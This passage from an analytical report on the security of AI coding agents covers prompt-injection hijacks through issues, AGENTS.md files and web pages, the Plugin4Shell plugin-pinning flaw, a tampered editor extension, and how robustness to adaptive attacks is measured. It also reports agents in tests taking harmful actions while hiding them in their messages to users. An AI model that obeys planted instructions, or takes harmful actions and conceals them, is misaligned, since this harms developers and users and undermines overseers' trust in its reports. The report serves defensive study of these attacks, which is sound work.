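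The shared cause was in the harnesses, which made assumptions about what they could trust.

At Anthropic, an instruction in an issue caused the attacker's code to run on the machine hosting the job. From there the researchers could read any file and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's service. Anthropic issued several patches as the researchers reported their findings, and eventually listed the flaw in the public vulnerability register as CVE-2026-54316.

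Google's harness relied on restricting the agent's shell commands and isolating its environment, but the researchers got around both. They could steal credentials and potentially tamper with software that Google's users would install. Google gave the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale, and changed Gemini CLI's trust rules for when nobody is there to approve its actions. The change was large enough to break some existing set-ups.

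The weakness at OpenAI involved AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex loads when it starts. The project's pipeline ran Codex in several stages, and an early stage could write to the file. An attacker who influenced that stage could leave instructions there, and later stages would load them as the project's own. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input, but Underhill notes that other organisations with multi-stage pipelines may still be exposed.

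Underhill doesn't say how often the attacks succeeded or whether anyone else had used them. The findings do show that the companies that build the agents had made the same kind of mistake with them as careless users do. Customers who copied the default configurations would have copied the mistake too.

### A pin that nobody checked

Developers can extend a coding agent with plugins, which may contain programs, connections to other tools, and skills (written instructions for particular tasks). Red Hat points out that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox and inherit all the user's permissions. In the set-up it describes, reinstalling a plugin installs whatever code its publisher offers at that time.

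Pinning is meant to solve this. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, gives each recorded version of a project an identifier calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different identifier. A plugin marketplace can review one version and record its identifier, and the agent should then install only that version.

In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR described Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI pinned plugins. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version from Git but did not check that they had received it. Git also accepts names chosen by a project's owner, and in some circumstances it can treat one as an identifier. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different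 code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Gemini CLI fetched plugins in another way but lacked the same check.

The agent could easily have checked the code it received by comparing its identifier with the pinned one and refusing to continue if they differed.

The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, with no action from the user. When a marketplace approves a new version, the agent fetches it, and the attacker can substitute other code at that point. The marketplace's reviewers would have seen only the harmless version. For the attack to work, the attacker must own the plugin's repository or have taken it over, and the site that hosts it must allow the misleading names. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them, but GitHub does not.

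AIR told the four vendors in June 2026. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix as of 18 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, since Google has retired the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (6 October 2026) names the same versions of Claude Code and Codex. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded for Copilot that its platform blocks names that imitate identifiers. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but the researchers reply that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. They are right, because Copilot can't rely on a rule that another site doesn't enforce. Google is directing Gemini CLI users to its newer product, Antigravity, and anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI will remain exposed.

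AIR says the whole attack chain is "proven end to end", which overstates its evidence. In earlier research, a plugin it had built spread to more than 26,000 agents before being taken down. It also reported 925 skills that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and that reached 134,000 agents. Those results make it plausible that an attacker could get control of a popular plugin, but they are separate pieces of research, and neither involved using Plugin4Shell against real users. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because the Cline release came seven months earlier.

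### The real extension in the wrong hands

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the Cursor editor's extension marketplace. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the incident lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the security company Phorion's analysis of an extension whose altered code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. The code tried to give the attacker lasting access to the developer's machine through SSH, a standard system for remote login. It also sent the attacker details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could use those names to decide which machines to return to.

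The login would have failed on most machines. Turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and on Macs a programming error often made it skip that step. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned that the attacker could immediately log in to a Mac that already had remote login turned on. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the scripts it left behind, so Cursor published clean-up tools and advised affected users to replace every credential accessible from the machine.

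Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company Cursor used to train and run models. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some stored data, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy the data. The data included records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode. A few records still contained credentials. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to place the altered extension on the servers that deliver extensions to users.

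Phorion reported finding the altered copy on Open VSX, from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions. Cursor later said that Open VSX never had it and that the attacker changed only Cursor's stored copies. Cursor had little reason to invent this account, because it places the failure in Cursor's own systems. Cursor also corrected the list of affected versions to 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, after the first reports had named only 2.1.313.

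At most 5,000 users received the altered extension over about 11 hours, or around 450 an hour. The Cline release was downloaded about 500 times an hour. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an upper limit on users and the second counts downloads, which can include automated systems. If people install a tool at a steady rate, the number who get a bad version is roughly proportional to how long it stays up. At 450 an hour, more than 20,000 users would have received the altered extension if Cursor had needed two days to notice. Automatic updates raise the install rate and leave less time to stop the spread.

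Cursor removed the extension, closed the marketplace while it checked the other extensions, rebuilt it, and replaced its own credentials. It says it last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked them. As of its update, it considered the incident contained.

### Model, harness or distribution

The failures in these cases were in the model, the harness or software distribution. The model failed if it obeyed planted text or made something up. The harness failed if it gave the model too much power or accepted something it should have checked. Distribution failed if the weak point was in storing, publishing or delivering software, which happens with or without AI. We can separate these failures by asking which attacks would still work against a perfectly robust model, one that never obeys a planted instruction and never invents a package.

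| Case | What failed | Would a perfectly robust model have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented packages | The model | Yes |
| Cline | The model, the harness and distribution | Probably, if the attacker came in through an issue |
| Black Hat findings | Mainly the harness, after the model obeyed an issue | Probably, if issues were the only way in |
| Plugin4Shell | The harness | No |
| Cursor's marketplace | Distribution | No |

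In the first case, the registry contributes by letting a stranger claim the package name the model invented. But registries have to accept new names from strangers, and the attack depends on the model sending people to that name. A harness that only checked whether the package existed would not help once the attacker had registered it. The harness would need other evidence that the package deserved trust.

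The Cline attack had the most mixed causes. The model followed an instruction from a stranger, the harness let it run shell commands, and the release job relied on a cache that the issue job could write to. Even then, the attacker could not have published anything on 17 February if Cline had deleted the right token. Khan notes that the techniques in the later steps were already well known. Before Cline added the agent, an attacker would normally have needed to contribute code or compromise a maintainer to get that far into the pipeline, but with the agent they only needed to file an issue.

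Underhill follows Novee in blaming the harnesses for the Black Hat findings. It is also fair to blame the models, because each attack began with a model following instructions in an issue. A perfectly robust model would have ignored those instructions, but no vendor has one, so the practical fix was to change the harness. The OpenAI case also shows how a harness can make a good model fail. By the time a later stage loads AGENTS.md, the attacker's words are in a file that the model is supposed to obey, and nothing shows that an outsider wrote them.

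The model had no part in the other two cases. In Plugin4Shell, the program around the model fetched the wrong code without using the model to choose which version to install. In the Cursor incident, the altered extension ran before the user had typed anything, and the same attack would have worked with a spell-checking extension. The stolen session records do connect the incident to AI, since coding agents read a great deal and companies keep the records for training. But the records would have contained the same credentials even if the model had resisted every planted instruction.

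Plugin4Shell and the Cursor incident share a cause. In both, changed code carried a label that people had good reason to trust. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said of the Cursor case that checking the publisher's name "doesn't help when the publisher is real". Checking the contents can help. An agent can compare a plugin with its pinned identifier, and an editor can check an extension against a signature that its publisher made with a key the marketplace doesn't hold. An attacker who has broken into only the marketplace can't forge that signature. A signature check would not have caught the bad Cline release if the attacker had obtained the signing key as well as the token.

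## Which failures do the most harm

An engineer who knows whether the model, the harness or the distribution failed knows where to fix it. With limited time, they also have to decide which failure to fix first, based on how much harm each one does.

### Five failures on six criteria

The table compares ordinary insecure code (written with no attacker involved), flaws planted through shared code or web pages, poisoned models, and hijacked agents in two settings. In the last row, "seen in use" means the failure has occurred in real software, and "demonstrated" means researchers have made it work. All five failures have at least been demonstrated.

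| | Ordinary insecure code | Planted flaw | Poisoned model | Hijacked agent, developer's machine | Hijacked agent, build pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reached | Few per flaw, very many in total | Users of one product | Possibly users of many products | One developer, then whatever their accounts reach | Everyone who installs the release |
| Privileges gained | The flawed program's | The flawed program's | The flawed program's | The developer's | The pipeline's, sometimes including publishing |
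| Time to detection | Months or years | Months or years | Probably longest | Minutes to never | Hours for a bad release, longer for a quiet theft |
| Reversibility | Good, once someone finds it | Good, if the team also finds the source | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Cost to the attacker | Only the search for a flaw | High | High and uncertain | Low | Very low |
| Evidence | Seen in use | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, with real attempts | Very probably seen in use |

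These entries are judgements, and some are firmer than others. The failures differ in how many people they reach. An ordinary flaw affects only the users of the product that contains it, but assistants produce such flaws all the time. A planted flaw affects the one product the attacker targeted, while a poisoned model could put the same flaw into many products, wherever the trigger appears. An attacker on a developer's machine starts with one victim and needs that person's credentials to reach anyone else. If the attacker is in a pipeline that publishes software, the next release spreads the attack to the software's users.

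A vulnerability in finished code, whatever its origin, initially gives an attacker only the program's own privileges, so the first three columns have the same entry for privileges. A hijacked agent on a developer's machine can use the developer's files, keys and accounts. A hijacked pipeline agent starts with its own job's credentials, but at Cline a shared cache let an attacker get from a job with almost no privileges to the credentials for publishing.

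Ordinary flaws go unnoticed because nobody is looking for the specific check that is missing. Planted flaws last at least as long, because the attacker picks ones that pass the tests, and a backdoor activates only when its trigger is present. Theft from a developer's machine may leave no visible sign. But many people can notice a bad public release, and Cline's lasted eight hours.

A patch removes an ordinary flaw but can't recover stolen data. If the flaw was planted, the team also has to find the file or page that misled the assistant, or the assistant may reintroduce the flaw on the next request. A company that discovers a poisoned model must replace it and then check everything the model wrote. A developer can replace stolen credentials and rebuild a machine, but can't take back leaked source code. A publisher can withdraw a compromised release in minutes, but every user who installed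 it still has to clean up.

The effort required of the attacker varies most. Ordinary flaws arise without an attacker's help, so the attacker only has to find one. Planting a flaw took thousands of trial queries in the XOXO experiments and also required permission to commit code. Poisoning training data may cost little money, but the attacker waits months without knowing whether it worked. An attacker has to persuade a developer to open a hostile repository, but can reach a pipeline agent that answers every new issue simply by filing one.

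The evidence is strongest for ordinary flaws, which appear in published vulnerability records. Planted flaws and poisoned models have worked only in researchers' tests, apart from one thinly reported theft. Researchers have hijacked agents on developers' machines many times, and strangers have left hidden instructions on GitHub. The evidence for pipelines includes the Cline release, in which the attacker probably used the issue-reading agent. *GitInject* (2026) tested live injection attacks in working automated pipelines and found that limiting an agent to giving advice stopped it from merging code on its own but left its reviews untrustworthy. A hijacked reviewer could therefore help a planted flaw pass review.

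### How many runs meet an attack

Suppose a planted instruction succeeds once in a thousand tries. If agents carry out a million runs (a run being one task from request to finish) and every run meets such an instruction, the result is 1,000 compromises. More generally, with N runs, a share q that meet an attack, and a success rate p,

expected compromises = N × q × p

Prompt injection tests measure how often attacks succeed, and every test run includes an attack. In real use, the harm depends just as much on how often coding assistants encounter attacks.

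| Share of runs that meet an attack | Runs that meet one, per million | Compromises at p = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

The last row uses the rate of attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, and assumes that each run reads one random item. Their search missed some attacks, but even if it missed 99% of them, a million runs would include only about 30 attacks and result in 0.03 compromises.

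Web pages are a larger source of exposure. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Most of these would not hurt a coding agent. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, and thousands of others were meant to stop automated readers from reusing personal or copyrighted material. In the full collection, which added pages from two other search services, only 141 pages contained attempts to inject commands, and 10 contained attempts to extract secrets or hidden prompts.

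An agent may read many pages per run. If each of a million runs read 100 random pages, agents would meet about 800 injected pages, and at p = 0.1% fewer than one would succeed. Counting only the 151 pages with commands or attempts at theft, agents would meet about 13, giving an expected 0.013 compromises. (This treats all 151 as part of the main crawl, which slightly inflates the figure.) The assumed p is not unreasonably low. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise injected pages, compliance reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, but was 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure. However, summarising a page is very different from running a command.

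The main weakness of the calculation is that agents don't read pages at random. One poisoned page in a popular library's documentation could alone expose 100,000 runs, enough for 100 compromises. If a project's agent reads every issue, an attacker who files one makes q equal to 1 for that project, however low the average is across GitHub.

Exposure is also growing. Google's scans of the public web found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would triple the number in a year. Google's researchers saw few advanced attacks and judged much of what they found to be pranks and experiments. Both scans started by looking for known phrases, so they could have missed a malicious request worded like ordinary documentation.

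### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, counts cases of ordinary insecure code. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Its coverage began in May 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

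According to *About Vibe Security Radar*, Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker starts from a public advisory, finds the change that fixed the vulnerability, and follows the file's history back to the change that introduced it. It then looks for the signature of one of 40 coding tools, such as a co-author line, and uses a language model to check whether that change caused the vulnerability. A tool that leaves no signature isn't counted, so the tracker can't fairly rank one assistant against another.

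The tracker found 78 cases in 46,831 advisories, but it could trace only the 24% that came with a fix, or roughly 11,200. The cases make up 0.2% of all advisories and 0.7% of the traceable ones, and even the higher share leaves out all unsigned AI code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech laboratory calls the count, then 74, a lower bound. He points to OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but yielded only about 20 confirmed cases because most traces of AI were gone. From projects like this, he estimates that the true number is five to ten times the 74 counted then, or about 370 to 740.

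Most published vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. According to *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI helped to discover, of which attackers had exploited 14. That is 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Google's figures suggest a lower rate of 0.2–0.4%. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 18 vulnerabilities a month, while monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers exploit AI-written flaws at similar rates, Zhao's estimate implies roughly one to ten exploited cases.

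Public records also cover mainly software that other people install or reuse. A small company's custom web application seldom gets an advisory, yet people use vibe coding most for such applications, describing what they want and letting the AI write nearly all the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) audited deployed vibe-coded applications and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. About two thirds of the flaws were rated critical or high. AI agents did the auditing, followed by a validation step.

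### Sheer volume or stolen credentials

People who put everyday insecure code first can argue that it has more opportunities to arise. An attacker must reach the agent during a run to hijack it, whereas any run that writes code can introduce a flaw that an attacker finds years later. In Wu and colleagues' deliberately difficult tests, frontier agents also left most of their working programs vulnerable. Review may help less than one would hope. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that a pull request's effect on vulnerabilities made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it.

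The same study also provides the best counterevidence, since 98.53% of those pull requests caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at more than 60 million bug fixes and found that the previous change to the same file came from an agent less often than chance would predict. Results varied by agent. People reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones, but OpenHands' changes 34% more often. Neither study rules out a security problem, because a file can change many times before anyone fixes a vulnerability in it. But they do raise the question of how many flaws AI has added, since an assistant adds nothing to the total if a human would have written the same unsafe query.

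The argument for ranking hijacked agents first is that each successful attack can do more harm. A stolen publishing credential can expose everyone who uses the software published with it, whereas a vulnerable search page exposes one application. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies the central risk as agents' growing authority and the limited oversight of their actions, since familiar weaknesses do direct harm once an agent acts on them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes how a report by OWASP, a software security organisation, went from listing plausible threats in its 2025 edition to citing registered vulnerabilities, vendor notices or breach reports for nearly every category in 2026. Coding agents account for most of the new attack data.

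Some of the harm would happen without AI. The security blog Jankesec describes a campaign against the pipelines of seven projects. In one of them, the attacker tried to hijack an AI agent, and Claude blocked the attempt. Ordinary token theft worked against Trivy, a security scanner with over 100 million downloads a year. The attacker deleted 178 of its releases and published a malicious editor extension. The Trivy case confirms how much damage a stolen pipeline credential can do, and shows that attackers can get one without hijacking an AI agent.

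Loss figures would help to settle the matter, but the accounts of the Cline and Cursor incidents count downloads and users, not money.

If 1% of runs left an exploitable flaw, a figure assumed only for illustration, a million runs would leave 10,000 flaws, and attackers would exploit 130 of them at VulnCheck's rate. The web-page estimate gave 0.013 hijacks for the same million runs. Hijacks would therefore do more total harm only if the average hijack did about 10,000 times as much damage as the average exploited flaw. If attackers exploited 0.2% of flaws, the average hijack would have to do about 1,600 times as much damage. A hijacked pipeline might do that much, but the typical hijack of one developer's machine almost certainly would not.

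The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary insecure code has caused the most total harm so far, and that the hijacking of a pipeline agent is the worst single event to plan for. Hijacks on developers' machines rank next, and planted flaws and poisoned models rank last. Poisoned models rank so low because nobody has caught one causing harm outside a laboratory, although they are also the failure that people would be slowest to catch.

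This whole ranking is uncertain because q is so poorly known. If a hijack does 1,000 times the damage of an exploited flaw, hijacks and exploited flaws do equal total harm when 130 runs in a million meet a serious attack. That rate is only ten times the estimate from random web pages, and attackers who choose their targets could easily exceed it. The companies that operate coding agents can best measure the real rate, since the text that reaches the model passes through their systems.

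## How resistance to attack is measured

The estimate of harm from hijacked agents assumed a value for p, the success rate of an attack that reaches an agent. Researchers can measure p in a laboratory, but their results for the same model vary widely. Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, range from 0.5% to 63%. These figures may all be correct, because the researchers counted different things.

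### Attempts, scenarios and k tries

Each test scenario consists of a task from an honest user, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. An attempt is one run of the agent on a scenario with one version of the attacker's text.

The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that work. A scenario is "broken" if at least one attempt at it works, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios that are broken. Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of an attacker's k attempts at a scenario works, averaged over the scenarios.

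Suppose a test makes n attempts on each of S scenarios, and cᵢ of the attempts on scenario i succeed. Then

attempt-level rate = (1/S) Σ cᵢ/n

success within k = (1/S) Σ [ 1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all turn out to be failures. Setting k = 1 gives the attempt-level rate, and setting k = n gives the scenario-level rate, so all three are readings from one curve. A success rate published without its k could come from anywhere on it.

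An attack's success rate can differ widely depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In a hypothetical test of 10 scenarios with 100 attempts each, 10 successes in total give an attempt-level rate of 1%. The scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all the successes fall in one scenario and 100% if each falls in a different scenario.

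The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 10 attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rate rises more slowly because scenarios differ. Some are broken within a few attempts, and further successes there don't raise the rate, while in others all 100 attempts fail.

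### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set is a collection of attack texts that researchers replay against each new system. The test takes few resources to run, anyone with the set can repeat it, and every system faces the same attacks. However, a defence can become good at blocking those attacks and remain weak against others. An adaptive attacker instead revises the attack after seeing how the system responds.

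*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers on these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

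Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program generates candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring texts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the candidates and the researchers keep retraining it on the scores. In another, a language model makes small changes to the most successful texts. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

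Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, the best of the filters, let through 71%.

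Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats the outside text as hostile if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The automated search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code.

An automated search can itself miss a lot. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences it succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers succeeded in all of them. (That 100% is a collective score. It took only one person to break each case.)

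Failing a fixed set of old attacks shows that a system is weak, but passing may only mean that the system has seen those attacks before. Even a strong adaptive test can't establish that a defence works. At most, as Nasr and colleagues put it, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a generous budget and, against the filters, let them see how confident the filter was in each verdict. They defend this as normal practice in security, where the aim is to test the defence rather than the attacker's persistence. A more serious limit here is that their benchmarks covered general tool use and text tasks, not coding agents. The paper makes a very good case for how to test, but its percentages don't carry over to a current coding agent.

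### What 464 attackers managed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that included coding agents. Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and there was $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

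In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the model worked in a software repository, often a copy of a real open-source project. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. They could see the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which tool call they had to get the agent to make, and could read the agent's response before trying again.

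In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user did not reveal it. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model graded the message. Because both conditions had to be met, the published rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its message passed the check only 23.7% of the time, so it took the action roughly four times as often as the attack success rate.

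Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attempts succeeded least often in coding, at 2.51%, compared with 3.13% for operating a computer through its screen and 4.82% for other tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding transcripts, which came from real tools, resembled what the models had seen in safety training.

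General ability was a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, the correlation between ability and robustness was weak and could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more, with the Claude and GPT families the most robust.

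Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, since real attackers rarely see the whole conversation. The participants did have that advantage, but an average over 464 people of mixed ability understates what the best of them could do. When the organisers later replayed 2,679 selected successful attacks on every model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition. Testing only a single turn may also understate the risk. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Jailbreaks are a different attack, so this shows only that persistence can help an attacker.

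When replayed, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks built against weak models, and that score would be almost no evidence of how well it resists attack.

Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half of the time when the organisers replayed them on the same model. The harm estimates set p at 0.1%, which is a reasonable guess for text left on a random web page. But if an attacker has rehearsed on their own copy of the assistant, p for the one real attempt could be closer to 50% than to 0.1%. The attacker would need to reproduce the victim's conversation closely, as the replays did, and usually can't. But an agent that answers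 every new issue on an open project gets nearly the same prompt each time, and an outsider can often read that prompt. This is another reason to treat the hijacking of a pipeline agent as the event to plan for.

### A benchmark of 1,130 attacks

Gray Swan and its partners then collected attacks on 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 that worked across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on this benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

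| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 at equal odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Sol failed more often on a single attempt than Opus 5 did within 15 attempts. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, with a failure rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts.

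Anthropic produced these figures for both its own models and other companies' models. It tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. If so, the comparison favors the other companies' models. The choice of attacks, however, could favor Claude. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because the attacks were developed against that model. All the other models faced attacks developed on a different model, and the competition showed that such attacks can transfer poorly to a robust model.

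The benchmark also has only 28 scenarios. If each counts equally, one scenario accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so Opus 5's 2.0% is about half a scenario. Its lead over Claude Mythos 5, at 2.6%, is a sixth of a scenario and means very little. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol equals five scenarios, which is harder to dismiss.

The set is also fixed, although human attackers adapted its contents to other models before the organisers froze it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, citing Nasr and colleagues, and also reports tests with attackers that learn.

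### Forty coding scenarios

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, training and human advice. It made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The results below are for models without extra safeguards. ("Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.)

| Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Broken at equal odds |
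| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |

The last column is again a calculation. With thinking on, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes against Opus 5. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of breaking a given scenario within 200 attempts would be

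1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67.5%

and the attacker would break about 27 of the 40. It broke 13. The successes are concentrated in a minority of scenarios, where they average about three and a half per 200 attempts, or 1.7%.

The results of Anthropic's computer use test, which has 14 scenarios, are more extreme. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all 15 or so successes came from one scenario. The average doesn't match the success rate in any scenario, because the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that one and never in the other 13.

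Having an agent's weaknesses concentrated in a few scenarios helps a developer who can find out what those scenarios have in common and fix it. But if a team's own work resembles one of those scenarios, the average across all scenarios will make the agent look much safer than it is for them.

The 27 unbroken coding scenarios aren't necessarily safe either. An attack that fails 200 times in a row on one scenario could still have a true success rate there as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), nearly the average for the broken scenarios. The test can't rule out that weakness in any particular scenario, but it is very unlikely that many of the 27 have it, since the attacker would then have broken some of them.

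Anthropic groups this test under robustness to adaptive attackers, which is only partly accurate. It trained Shade on these 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models, then used it on the new ones, so Shade was adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. The improvement over Opus 4.8, from 7.03% to 0.56%, may be partly because Shade was trained against models more like Opus 4.8, though Anthropic doesn't say which models it used. The drop seems too large for this to explain all of it, and Opus 5 also did much better in the computer-use test, where Anthropic says it optimised the attacker directly against the test cases.

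In another respect, the test is harsh. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know the exact scenario and that repeated attempts on a live target are likely to get them noticed, though both points apply less to an attacker who practices beforehand.

The evidence on whether thinking makes an agent safer is mixed, so a team can't assume that turning it on will help. Thinking reduced successful attempts on Opus 4.8 by more than half in the coding scenarios, and Kimi K2 resisted replayed attacks slightly better with it. But attackers broke 13 scenarios on Opus 5 with thinking and 8 without, a difference that could be chance. In Anthropic's browser test, where agents read hostile web pages, 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking and 17.8% without.

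A good score in one setting may not carry over to another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in 0.45% of attempts in the coding scenarios and 29.7% in the browser test. Sonnet 5 failed in less than 1% of attempts in both. A coding agent that looks up documentation in a browser can be attacked in both settings, so if it ran on Mythos 5, a coding score alone would greatly understate the risk.

Scores also go out of date with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and by November the newsletter thezvi was reviewing the card for Mythos 5.2. Robustness did not rise steadily with ability in the earlier models, so the Opus 5 figures can't replace tests of its successors.

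These success rates don't measure how often the agent finished its task, so each needs to appear alongside the task-completion rate from the same runs.

### How much a zero allows

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the browser test's 129 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, shows how easily people read such a result as a solution.

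Suppose that a share r of all scenarios of this kind would break. The chance that 129 randomly chosen ones all hold is (1 − r)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If the true share were 2.3%, a test of this size would still produce zero successes one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same upper bound. By that rule, a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

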